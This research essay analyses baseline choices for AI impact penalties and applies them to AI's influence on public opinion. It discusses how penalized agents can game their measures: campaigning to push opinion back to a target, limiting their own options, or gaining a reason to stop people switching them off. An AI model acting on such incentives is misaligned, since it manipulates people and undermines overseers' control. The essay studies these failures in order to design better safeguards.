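In the 2020 LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika) argued that designers sometimes want an agent to offset, or undo, the effects of its own actions. In one example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. In the fuller version, from the 2020 paper, wind then knocks over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. In the inaction baseline, the agent never left, so the door stayed shut and the vase is whole. The agent therefore has a reason to close the door. It has no such reason under the stepwise inaction baseline, because once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, and so that baseline includes the broken vase.

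The inaction baseline thus makes an agent close the door, which people want, and put the other vase back on the belt, which they don't. Krakovna distinguishes the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. Nobody wanted the door open for its own sake, but saving the vase from the belt was the purpose of the task. Lindner and colleagues add that designers usually reward a sign of completion, such as the vase leaving the belt, and can't list every consequence they want it to have. An unlisted consequence earns no reward, so only the penalty affects how the agent treats it. They suggest drawing a causal graph and letting the agent undo any effects except those that follow from reaching the goal. This requires a reliable graph and a task with a definite goal.

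Krakovna proposes two repairs and argues for them in the post, but doesn't test them. One is to reward the agent in every state where the task stays done, for example by giving it 1 point for each step the vase is whole. In the simplified version with discounted unreachability, a vase on the floor would then bring a reward of 1 point per step and a penalty of 0.2, so the agent would leave it there. But with a measure that counts gains, the penalty is 5, and the agent would let the vase break unless the designers raised the reward or lowered $\beta$.

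Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this fix. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm that comes with the finished task. Some tasks never reach a finished state because their reward arrives gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to stop people from switching it off. They concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline.

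The other repair restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. When the agent collects its 50 points, the vase is on the floor and would stay there if the agent did nothing more, so putting it back on the belt would now be a deviation. In the door example, the agent earns its reward only at the shop, so the door stays shut in the baseline until the agent arrives. If the wind rose after that, the open door would already be part of the baseline. Krakovna therefore adds an inaction rollout at each restart, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from then on. The repair also depends on rewards being rare, because a reward at every step would restart the baseline at every step and make it equivalent to the stepwise baseline.

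### Bringing 58% back to 50%

Suppose developers penalize the AI in the invented opinion example every year for the 8-point gap between actual support (58%) and support on the no-AI path (50%). The AI could end the penalty by campaigning against the view until support fell to 50%. Its score would then improve because it had moved opinion a second time.

Returning total support to 50% doesn't ensure that each person holds the view they would have held without the AI. If the AI persuaded 8 people out of a hundred and dissuaded nobody, the campaign has to turn 8 of the 58 supporters against the view, and the penalty is the same whether or not those are the 8 the AI persuaded.

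| | Support | Gap from the no-AI path | People whose view differs from what it would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 58% | 8 points | 8 |
| Campaign turns the 8 whom AI persuaded | 50% | 0 points | 0 |
| Campaign turns 8 supporters at random | 50% | 0 points | about 14 |
| Campaign turns 8 who would have been supporters anyway | 50% | 0 points | 16 |

A random campaign would change back only about 1 of the 8 people AI had persuaded. The other 7 would keep their new view, and about 7 people who would have supported the view anyway would now reject it. The gap would fall to zero, but the number of people whose view AI has changed would rise from 8 to about 14. A measure that compared each person with their own no-AI path would detect this, but it would require knowing what each person would have thought without AI, which is much harder to estimate than the 50%.

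Nobody trains chatbots on yearly national surveys, so a system is unlikely to learn this trick by itself soon, but a company could use it deliberately. If a regulator allowed a gap of 5 points, the company could instruct its model to argue against the view until support had dropped by 3 points, and the company would then comply with the limit.

Many users would probably dislike such a campaign if they knew about it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. That objection applies as much to a campaign for 50% as to the influence that produced 58%.

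### When undoing AI's influence is repair

We can't use the baseline to decide which changes AI should undo. When a reader asked whether a baseline could be good or bad, Vika replied that it describes what happens by default, not what should happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact rather than a standard for judging performance. But an agent penalized for its distance from the baseline does best at the baseline, so it has a reason to treat 50% as a target, although nobody has argued that 50% is the right level of support.

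Closing the door is clearly a repair, because it removes the cause of the damage, nobody has come to rely on the door being open, and it does no new harm. Some corrections of opinion come close to this. Suppose a chatbot gave users a false crime figure and some of them changed their views on prison sentences because of it. If the company sends those users the right figure, it removes the cause and leaves them to reconsider. Developers can also stop a model from favouring one side in future answers. Neither step guarantees a return to 50%, because people may keep their new view even after seeing the right figure. A penalty on the gap would therefore favour a campaign that brought opinion back to 50% over an honest correction that didn't.

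How much time has passed also matters. Naiff and Goel observe that the inaction baseline rewards reversal regardless of the harm it may do. They think that short-term offsetting is often fine, as with the door, but that undoing old changes can cause severe harm because people have since made decisions based on them. Someone who changed her mind nine years ago may have chosen a career or joined a party because of her new view. For her, a campaign to restore the earlier view would be a new intrusion, even if the original influence was improper.

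The hardest cases are changes that people welcomed. Lindner and colleagues' example of a good side effect is an agent that removes carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its task. To see the same problem with values, suppose a chatbot tells someone how farmers keep chickens. She checks the facts, thinks about them for a month, changes her view of meat and is glad she did. To restore her earlier view, the system would have to mislead her or get her to forget what she learned. Yet under the inaction baseline, her change counts the same as one caused by the chatbot deceiving someone.

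Some researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, doesn't count a change in a user's values as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their own values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging a course of events by the preferences the person holds at the end of it. A system would fail if the person, looking back, would have preferred a readily available alternative.

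Both tests would let the woman keep her new view of meat. But like weights learned from human feedback, they rely on people whom AI has already influenced, so thorough manipulation could pass them. Kanwal and Tran include a limit on manipulation alongside their test of endorsement. Judging by her earlier preferences wouldn't help, because she has since decided they were mistaken.

### Leaving the AI nothing to offset

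The undiscounted loss-only measures suggest basing the penalty instead on whether people can still come to hold the views they would have held without AI. If the 8 people whom AI persuaded can still change their minds, they have lost nothing, so the penalty is zero and the system has no reason to campaign. The penalty would apply if AI hid one side of an argument so thoroughly that people could no longer find it, or caused a moral tradition to die out without leaving a record, but not if it introduced people to ideas they would otherwise never have met.

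This is probably too lenient. AI could raise support from 50% to 95% without penalty as long as everyone could in principle change back. Discounting would help, because it would count a view becoming harder to return to as a partial loss. But the 8-point gap would then be penalized again, and the reason to campaign would return, as it did for the discounted measures in Vase. There is also no established way to measure whether a person could still come to hold a given view.

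In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the agent's incentive to cause a change instead of penalizing the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm, and they suggest political beliefs as a possible example. Their method calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action. For example, a news recommender rewarded for clicks would get credit only for the clicks readers would have made with the beliefs they would have held after the default action. It would gain nothing by changing readers' beliefs or by changing them back.

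The recommender could still shift beliefs as a by-product of its other choices, so an 8-point gap could appear and stay. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They hypothesise that political beliefs are fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. This is plausible for one recommender among many, but much less so if most people get their answers from a few systems that lean the same way.

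### Restarting the baseline after a vote

Both of Krakovna's repairs need someone to say when the task is done. The first, a reward for every state in which the task stays done, might suit a public health service whose AI has to inform people about a vaccine. The operators could reward the AI for each year in which people know the facts. With a contested moral view, the same reward would give the AI an incentive to keep people from changing their minds, as with the system in the previous section that held opinion at 40%. Most of the shifts a chatbot causes aren't part of any task, so there is no task reward to extend.

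A more attractive counterpart to the second repair is to restart the no-AI path after a public vote. If a majority endorses a view, analysts could treat the matter as decided and measure AI's influence from there. Suppose the country in the example holds a referendum in year 10 and 58% vote yes. The new path starts at 58% and rises by 1 point a year, reaching 68% in year 20. Actual support that year is 76%, so the measured gap is 8 points. On the original path, support would be 60% and the gap would be 16 points.

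It would be reasonable to disregard the first 8 points if the voters had made up their own minds, but without AI the vote would have been a tie. AI changed the result, and the result then removed AI's influence from the calculation. In Vase, by contrast, the designers, not the agent, decided what earned 50 points. A system penalized for the gap would have a reason to influence the vote, or to get people to hold it early.

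Switching chatbots off shortly before the vote wouldn't be enough. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that were still present 14 days after people talked with a chatbot, which suggests that a two-week pause would leave some of the influence in place. The experiment asked people how immoral certain acts were and how much punishment those acts deserved, so it doesn't show how many votes would change.

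A stricter rule would restart the baseline only if the view would still have a majority after subtracting AI's estimated contribution. If 70% had voted yes and AI accounted for 8 points of that, 62% would remain, and a restart would be easier to defend. With a 58% yes vote, the same subtraction leaves only 50%, so analysts would have to keep the old baseline. But to apply this rule, they must estimate how people would have voted without AI, so they still have to work out the no-AI path that the vote was supposed to replace.

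## Does comparing one step at a time solve the problem?

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for each change only once, in the step when it makes the change. From the next step on, the change is part of the baseline, which removes the agent's reason to put the saved vase back on the belt. The table uses the same simplified Vase world and discounted unreachability penalty as the previous section.

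| Step | What the agent does | Actual vase | Vase if the agent had skipped this step | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the vase off | On the floor | On the second square | 0.1 |
| 2, leaving the vase | Nothing | On the floor | On the floor | 0 |
| 2, putting it back | Puts it on the belt | On the second square | On the floor | 0.1 |
| 3 to 20, in both cases | Nothing | Same as the baseline | Same as the actual vase | 0 |

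An agent that leaves the vase on the floor finishes with 49.9 points, and one that puts it back finishes with 49.8. With the inaction baseline, the scores were 46.1 and 49.8, because that baseline kept penalizing the agent for as long as the vase was whole.

Like the inaction baseline, comparing one step at a time gives the agent no reason to interfere. In Sushi, the dish moves along the belt even if the agent does nothing for a step, so the agent incurs a penalty only if it pushes the dish off.

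In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, three combinations did best across Sushi, Vase and the puzzle with the box in the corner: relative reachability with the stepwise baseline, attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. In a July 2020 post, Vika called the stepwise baseline the one "currently considered the best choice", then described a fundamental problem with it.

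### A vase dropped from a tower

Suppose the agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, and the vase takes three steps to reach the ground. For simplicity, the penalty counts only broken vases.

| Step | What the agent does | Actual vase | Vase if the agent had skipped this step | Extra broken vases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drops the vase | Falling | In the agent's hand | 0 |
| 2 | Nothing | Falling | Falling | 0 |
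| 3 | Nothing | Broken | Broken | 0 |

The agent receives no penalty for destroying the vase. At step 1, the vase is whole whether or not the agent takes its latest action. At step 3, it is broken either way, because skipping the latest action can't stop a vase that is already falling.

A reachability measure would detect this drop immediately, because once the agent lets go of a vase it can't catch, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is safe. But Krakovna and colleagues give a harder example, in which the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. At that moment the vase is still whole and the agent could still fetch it back, so the agent has lost very little reachability. This is why the penalty for putting the vase back was only 0.1 points in the first table, although doing so led to a broken vase.

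Researchers deal with delayed effects by using inaction rollouts. At each step they make two forecasts, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. Both assume that the agent does nothing from then on. For the vase on the belt, one forecast contains a broken vase and the other a whole one, so the agent pays for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt. The unreachability measure then becomes

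$$d = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} w_k \big(1 - R(x_k;\, y_k)\big), \qquad w_k = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^k$$

where $x_k$ is the forecast from the actual state for $k$ steps ahead, and $y_k$ is the forecast from the baseline for the same step. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, so the measure is a weighted average of unreachability over the whole future, with more weight on the near future.

In the simplified Vase world, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, the penalty for taking the vase off the belt is now about 0.2 points, and the penalty for putting it back is about 9.9 out of a possible 10. An agent that leaves the vase on the floor finishes with 49.8 points, compared with 39.9 for one that puts it back.

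The weights make an effect count for less the longer it is delayed. If we apply them to a count of broken vases, a vase that breaks $n$ steps after the action adds $\gamma^n$ to the measure. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, this is 0.98 for two steps, 0.37 for a hundred and about 0.00004 for a thousand. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli had used a simpler method that compares the two forecasts at one chosen future step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this method misses effects that happen after that step. Naiff and Goel likewise list choosing a long enough window as one of this baseline's unsolved problems.

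Rollouts also require a model of the world, but the model only has to predict what follows when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues' efficient way of computing rollouts assumes a world without chance. Their off-switch test involved chance, so they have no results of their own for the stepwise baseline there.

### The red light

Vika's main example is a delayed effect that rollouts predict correctly but don't prevent. An agent drives along a straight road from point A to point B and earns a reward on arrival. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent acts. The road has a red light with a pedestrian crossing.

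The car starts at rest in state $s_0$. Accelerating takes it to $s_1$, where it is moving towards the red light. If the agent then does nothing, the car runs the light, hits the pedestrian ($s_2$) and drives on ($s_3$). The agent can instead stop at the light ($s_4$) and accelerate again once the road is clear ($s_5$). Suppose that the agent gets 150 points for reaching B, loses 100 for a difference in whether the pedestrian gets hit, and faces no other penalties. These numbers are invented.

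| Move | Forecast after the move | Forecast if the agent does nothing instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ to $s_1$: accelerates | Car hits the pedestrian | Car stays at A, pedestrian is safe | 100 |
| $s_1$ to $s_2$ and $s_3$: does nothing | Car hits the pedestrian | Car hits the pedestrian | 0 |
| $s_1$ to $s_4$: brakes | Car stops, pedestrian is safe | Car hits the pedestrian | 100 |
| $s_4$ to $s_5$: accelerates again | Car drives on, pedestrian is safe | Car stays at the light, pedestrian is safe | 0 |

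The agent is penalized 100 points for accelerating because the rollout predicts the collision, whether or not it happens. At $s_1$ the collision has become the default, so the agent gets no further penalty for running the light but loses another 100 points for stopping. It ends with 50 points if it hits the pedestrian and −50 if it brakes.

A measure that counts only losses wouldn't penalize braking, because saving the pedestrian isn't a loss. But then the agent ends with 50 points whether or not it stops, and stopping delays its reward. No penalty scale makes this agent both set out and stop at the light. If the penalties were twice as large, for example, the agent would lose 200 points for accelerating, so it would stay at A.

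The inaction baseline is a world in which the car never left A and the pedestrian got across. The agent gets a penalty of 100 for hitting the pedestrian and none for stopping, so it stops.

In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the example shows the agent needs to know more about what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Vika disagreed, saying that the deviation measure should distinguish pedestrians from pigeons, and the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up. Vika seems right about the red light, because the measure in the table already values the pedestrian's safety at 100 points and the agent still has no reason to brake.

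Another reader, Adam Shimi, suggested comparing each possible next state with the current one. Just before the crossing, the pedestrian is alive, so hitting the pedestrian would count as a change even though it is what happens by default. Alex Turner liked this idea but saw a serious drawback. A running agent that could avoid being switched off would count its own shutdown as a large change and have a strong incentive to prevent it.

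### The same property helps and hurts

Stopping at the light is a form of offsetting because it undoes the acceleration. The stepwise baseline already includes past actions, so it removes both the incentive to put the vase back on the belt and the incentive to brake. Vika describes this as a trade-off between avoiding offsetting and penalizing delayed effects. Rollouts penalize the agent in advance for an expected effect, but they can't give it a reason to prevent that effect later. The starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off but brings back interference.

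Vika prefers to return to the inaction baseline and let the task reward discourage unwanted offsetting, as in the repairs described earlier. This gives up a practical advantage of the stepwise baseline, which designers can compute from the previous state alone. The inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the start, and standard reinforcement learning methods work most easily when the reward doesn't depend on such history. To avoid this problem, designers can draw a baseline state at random from the initial inaction rollout. They can also compute a single penalty at the start by comparing a forecast of the agent's whole plan with a forecast of inaction, but this needs a full model of the environment, including the effects of the agent's own actions.

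Naiff and Goel describe a middle course, in which the agent chooses a plan for the next $\tau$ steps and compares it with doing nothing for all of them. Within this window, the agent has a reason to undo its own temporary effects, such as an open door. After the window, those effects become part of the baseline. However, the agent may still offset something within the window that it should have left alone, and it still isn't penalized for effects that appear after the window ends.

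### An agent that limits its own options

Armstrong also objected that the stepwise penalty makes an agent time-inconsistent, by which he meant that the agent would give up reward now to restrict its own choices later. Someone who controlled that restriction could exploit the agent by demanding something in return for imposing it.

His example is a robot on a grid that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward for reaching a red button. Reaching the red button isn't the robot's goal, but the penalty depends on how well the robot could do it.

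In a version with partly invented numbers, the auxiliary reward is 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot starts 7 squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps, passes within 3 squares of the red one and ends 7 squares from it. The auxiliary reward is worth $0.9^7$, or about 0.48 points, from 7 squares away and $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, from 3 squares away. The penalty counts both the increase of 0.25 as the robot approaches the red button and the decrease of 0.25 as it moves away, about 0.50 in total.

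Now suppose that the final step onto the red button is always a step south, and that the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 14 turns. The direct route to the blue button doesn't require any steps south. With the block, the robot couldn't reach the red button before turn 15 from anywhere on its route, so the auxiliary reward drops to $0.9^{15}$, or about 0.21. The robot receives a single penalty of 0.27 for this drop. After that, its position doesn't affect when it could reach the red button, so it receives no further penalty on the way to the blue button. The block has reduced its total penalty from 0.50 to 0.27 without changing its route.

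Armstrong first presented this as a fault of the stepwise baseline, but the same trick works with the other two. They compare the robot with one that stayed 7 squares from the red button. The robot is penalized whenever it could get there sooner, so it would gain by making sure that it couldn't. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) concludes that the inconsistency comes not from the baseline but from measures that depend on the best the agent could do with its available actions, as attainable utility and reachability both do. If the measure depends only on the states of the world, the penalty is an ordinary reward function and the agent has no incentive to restrict its future actions.

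He calls even this result only "kinda" true, because it partly depends on how we describe the situation. We could treat "can't go south" as a property of the robot's state instead of a restriction on its actions. The robot would then count as consistent, but it would still look for states where it can't go south.

A penalty on percentage points of public support doesn't have this problem, because it measures what people think rather than what AI could make them think. But it still misses delayed effects.

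### A gap that grows by itself

In the invented opinion example, AI adds 0.8 points of support a year and the effects simply add up. Real changes of opinion may also spread. People who have changed their minds talk to friends, bring up children and vote for politicians who make the view more respectable. Suppose, then, that the gap between actual support and the no-AI path grows by 10% a year without any further help, and that AI's push of 0.8 points comes on top. If $g_t$ is the gap after $t$ years,

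$$g_t = 1.1\, g_{t-1} + 0.8, \qquad g_0 = 0, \qquad g_{10} = 0.8 \times \frac{1.1^{10} - 1}{0.1} \approx 12.75$$

In year 10, support is therefore 62.75%, compared with 50% on the no-AI path.

If AI had dropped out for year $t$ alone, the gap that year would have been $1.1\,g_{t-1}$. The actual gap is 0.8 points larger, so the stepwise penalty is 0.8 points every year and 8 points over ten years. The missing 4.75 points are the growth of AI's earlier pushes. The penalty omits this growth because each year's growth would have happened even if AI had done nothing that year.

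A perfect inaction rollout to year 10 restores these points to the penalty. The 0.8 points that AI adds in year 1 grow to $0.8 \times 1.1^9$, or 1.89 points, over the next nine years, so the penalty for year 1 is 1.89 instead of 0.8.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from the no-AI path | 0.80 | 4.88 | 12.75 |
| Stepwise penalty for the year | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sum of these penalties so far | 0.80 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
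| Penalty for the year with a rollout to year 10 | 1.89 | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| Sum of these penalties so far | 1.89 | 7.87 | 12.75 |

It is no coincidence that the last row ends at exactly 12.75. Let $F_t$ be the support forecast for year 10 if AI does nothing after year $t$. The penalty for year $t$ is then the difference between $F_t$ and $F_{t-1}$. As long as AI always pushes in the same direction, the sum is

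$$(F_1 - F_0) + (F_2 - F_1) + \dots + (F_{10} - F_9) = F_{10} - F_0 = 62.75 - 50 = 12.75$$

So perfect rollouts recover the whole gap in this case, but they don't give anyone a reason to reduce it. If AI did nothing in year 11, the gap would grow from 12.75 to about 14.0 points. Suppose the company instead tells users that its earlier answers leaned one way, and this keeps the gap at 12.75. The company is then penalized for the difference of about 1.3 points from doing nothing that year. If it stays silent, it gets no penalty. If AI stops pushing after year 10 and nobody corrects anything, the gap reaches 20.5 points by year 15 without any penalty in those five years. The company is like the car at $s_1$, which has already been penalized for the expected harm and has no reason to brake.

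If a regulator tried to fix this by giving credit for moves back towards the no-AI path, the yearly amounts would always add up to the final gap, even when AI pushes in both directions. This is the same as using the inaction baseline, which creates an incentive to campaign against the view until support is back at 50%.

The forecasts also have to be accurate. If the gap grows by 10% a year but analysts assume 5%, their penalties add up to 10.06 points, and if they assume 15%, the total is 16.24. The penalty for year 1 depends on a nine-year forecast of how opinion spreads, and errors in the growth rate compound.

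A longer window, as in Naiff and Goel's middle course, doesn't avoid the choice. Two five-year windows contribute 4.88 points each, for a total of 9.77. If the regulator allowed 5 points per window, the AI would comply both times and still end up 12.75 points from the no-AI path.

The yearly figure of 0.8 is still useful. It measures how strongly AI is influencing the society now, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether a current system should change. But adding up ten such figures does not give AI's effect on the society.

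### What each generation takes as normal

People make a similar mistake without any formal penalty. *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (Pauly, 1995) describes how each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it first encounters as natural and measures losses from there, even though earlier generations had already depleted those stocks. Each generation may see only a modest decline while the total loss becomes very large.

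The evidence that this happens is fairly broad. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages, or with different amounts of experience, see changes in the natural environment. In 55 of the 64 results that could be classified, older people had higher baselines, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or noticed more decline. For the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish, the figure was 22 out of 23. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

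The review counts only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. The studies it covers scored an average of only 2 out of 5 for quality. Soga and Gaston also suspect that fisheries researchers who found no difference between age groups may not have published their results. Still, it would take many unpublished studies to cancel out a count of 55 out of 64.

The syndrome differs slightly from the stepwise inaction baseline. Each new generation compares the present with what it saw when it was young, not with what would have happened without fishing. This is a starting-state baseline that resets with every generation, and it leads to two errors. In the self-feeding example, someone who first pays attention in year 5 finds support at 49.9%. By year 10 it has risen by 12.9 points. If they blame AI for the whole rise, they wrongly include 5 points that would have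 come anyway. They also miss the 4.9 points that AI and its after-effects had already added by year 5.

A developer could make the same mistake much faster. Suppose it checks each new model only against the previous one and allows the new model to lean 1 point further on some question. After ten releases, the latest model could lean 10 points further than the original, although every release passed the check. If the developer kept the original model's answers, it could measure this drift, but not how far the public had moved in the meantime.

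Schneier and Raghavan (2024), in *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, apply Pauly's idea to a social norm, how much privacy people expect online. They want regulators to stop comparing today's practices with a shifting baseline. Fisheries scientists base catch limits on what a healthy marine ecosystem would look like. Schneier and Raghavan would likewise start from a healthy technological ecosystem, which they describe as one that respects people's privacy rights while letting companies recover their costs.

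This approach works well for fish, because scientists can estimate how large a catch a stock can sustain and hardly anyone wants the stock to collapse. For privacy, it already depends on a judgment about rights. For a society's views on punishment or the treatment of animals, people disagree about what would count as a healthy shift, and AI may be changing that disagreement too.

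## What counts as the AI doing nothing?

Both inaction baselines require imagining a world in which the agent does nothing. This is easy with the tidying robot, because a robot that stands still doesn't change the office. It is harder when the agent is steering a car, or when a society has come to rely on AI.

### Off, idle or dull

Designers can mean several things by "nothing". *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* uses a baseline in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the signal that starts the AI along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI's impact is the difference between the world we should expect if the signal gets through and the world we should expect if it doesn't. They note that people who find that the AI hasn't started will probably try again. Unless the AI disregards those later attempts, the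 baseline is a world in which it starts a little late.

Krakovna and colleagues use the noop instead. Their baseline policy takes it at every step, so the agent is present but idle. In a toy world this hardly differs from never turning the agent on, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, an idle robot still blocks part of a corridor. With values, the difference could be larger. A teacher who knows that chatbots can write essays may change her mind about the point of homework, even if she never uses one. That change counts as an effect of AI if the baseline is a world where nobody built chatbots, but not if it is a world where everyone knows about chatbots that sit idle. Armstrong and Levinstein would reduce this kind of effect by sealing the AI in a box so that people can't tell whether it is running, which isn't an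 option for a product with millions of users.

The remaining option is a default policy, a simple and safe routine that the agent could follow instead of its own plan. Designers need one when taking no action is dangerous.

### Coffee on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that drives a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing (a "noop") at any point, the car leaves the road and crashes. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, designers compare the effects of the agent's latest action with that crash. The crash would have spilled any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

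To see how the penalties work out, suppose that a spilled coffee counts for 1 point and a wrecked car for 100.

| What the agent does | Noop baseline, losses only | Noop baseline, losses and gains | "Follow the road" baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers, keeps the coffee in the cup | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| Steers, spills the coffee | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Does nothing and crashes | 0 | 0 | 101 |

A measure that counts only losses relative to the crash penalizes neither spilling the coffee nor crashing. If the measure also counts gains, the undamaged car and the unspilled coffee are both deviations from the crash. The agent then loses 101 points for driving carefully and can reduce that penalty by one point by tipping out the coffee. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default, which puts the penalties in the right order.

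They add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. For example, "follow the road" wouldn't work for a cooking robot. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help either. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving, so doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash. Experts could write a safe policy for each task, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues considered the problem unsolved for any task that needs continuous control. Alex Turner has suggested training a deliberately "dumber" policy to use as the default, which would give designers some idea of what normally happens.

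Choosing a default also means deciding what is normal. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. A developer could treat either refusing to answer or listing arguments on both sides as the default. In an invented trial, 58% of users think eating meat is wrong after the chatbot's usual answer, 55% after a refusal and 51% after the list. The usual answer then has an effect of 3 percentage points compared with the refusal and 7 compared with the list, and we can't determine from the data which default is right. Simulations of recommender systems involve a similar choice, since a recommender that picks items at random can stand in for having no recommender.

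### The driver who never left home

Krakovna discussed driving in an online exchange with Rohin Shah, first author of the paper on inferring preferences from the state a robot finds. They were asking what people mean when they say someone else's action had an impact on them.

Suppose another car comes towards you and stays in its lane. The stepwise baseline compares this with the other driver falling asleep at the wheel, while the inaction baseline compares it with the driver never having left the garage. Under the stepwise baseline, every driver who stays awake would then count as having a huge impact on you at every moment, which isn't how people experience traffic. Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline had problems, and said she should have called inaction in general the natural choice, not its stepwise form.

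Shah doubted that this was better. For an artificial agent, the comparison can start when the episode starts, but a human life has no such obvious starting point. If other drivers never leave home in the baseline, its roads are always empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour, which seemed wrong to him.

Shah preferred to compare what an agent does with what the person expected it to do. Krakovna replied that this is also a counterfactual, because someone has to work out how the world would have unfolded if it had gone as expected. It also requires a lot of subjective information from the person, who may not have one clear expectation. For example, she said, you can be surprised by someone's behaviour and still think you should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that his baseline was a counterfactual, and he had no clear way to put it into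 code, but he had offered it as an account of human intuition, not as a penalty. He was suggesting that there might be no natural baseline. Krakovna also thought it was an open question whether any baseline could meet all the sensible criteria.

Shah's alternative explains why people don't feel an impact from ordinary traffic, but it would be a poor measure of how AI changes values. People who have grown used to AI that leans one way would report no impact, much as the youngest fishers noticed less depletion.

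### "AI stops today" and "AI never came"

A society that depends on AI is like the car that is already moving. Suppose schools mark essays with AI, offices keep their records with it, and most people use it to search for information. If all AI stopped today, lessons and office work would be disrupted until people rebuilt the older ways of doing things. This is quite different from a world where AI never came, in which schools still have enough people to mark essays and anyone with a question looks it up or asks a friend.

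In the invented opinion example, support for a view stands at 58% in year 10 and reaches 59.8% in year 11 if AI continues. If all AI stopped at the end of year 10 and opinion returned to its old pace of change, support would be 59% in year 11. But a year of cancelled lessons and lost work could also change people's views, and nobody knows in which direction. The table assumes a change of 4 points either way.

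| World in year 11 | Support | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues | 59.8% | |
| AI never came | 51% | 8.8 points |
| AI stopped, no disruption | 59% | 0.8 points |
| AI stopped, disruption lowers support | 55% | 4.8 points |
| AI stopped, disruption raises support | 63% | −3.2 points |

When disruption lowers support, 4 of the 4.8 points come from losing AI suddenly and 0.8 from AI's influence during the year. When disruption raises support, AI seems to lower it, although AI has been raising support for ten years.

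A government considering a ban needs the figures for a world where AI stops, including the disruption, while someone who wants to know how far AI has moved collective values needs the 8.8 points. Researchers can study real outages and temporary bans, but these are a poor way to estimate the 8.8 points because they add a disruption and leave ten years of earlier influence in place. Phasing AI out slowly would reduce the disruption, but people would still hold the views they had formed with its help.

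### One person, one system or all AI

The roads in Shah's objection are empty only if all the drivers stay at home. If just one does, traffic is about the same as before. "Without AI" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that one person doesn't use AI, that one company withdraws its system, or that there is no AI at all. A measurement at one of these scales may be a poor guide to the others.

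A study of social media found that even the sign of the answer can change. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked US college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The final samples contained 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and deactivating it for a given sum, until the researchers had narrowed the student's price to a $20 range. A computer would then generate a real offer for a randomly selected student, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

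The researchers first asked each student about being the only one to leave while everyone else stayed. They then described a large deactivation at the student's university and asked how much the student would need to be paid to leave if all other participating students had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked whether the student would want everyone's account deactivated, including their own, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for that.

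| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| To leave when others have also been offered money to leave | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
| For all participating students to leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

So the average user wanted money to leave by themselves but would have paid to have everyone leave, themselves included. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid something for this joint deactivation, compared with 46% of Instagram users.

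Bursztyn and colleagues explain the reversal by the cost of being left out. Let $u(1, X)$ be the value that a person gets from using the platform when a share $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0, X)$ the value she gets from staying off it. If nobody uses the platform, its value to her is zero. Then

$$\text{value of her own access} = u(1,X) - u(0,X), \qquad \text{value of the platform's existence} = u(1,X)$$

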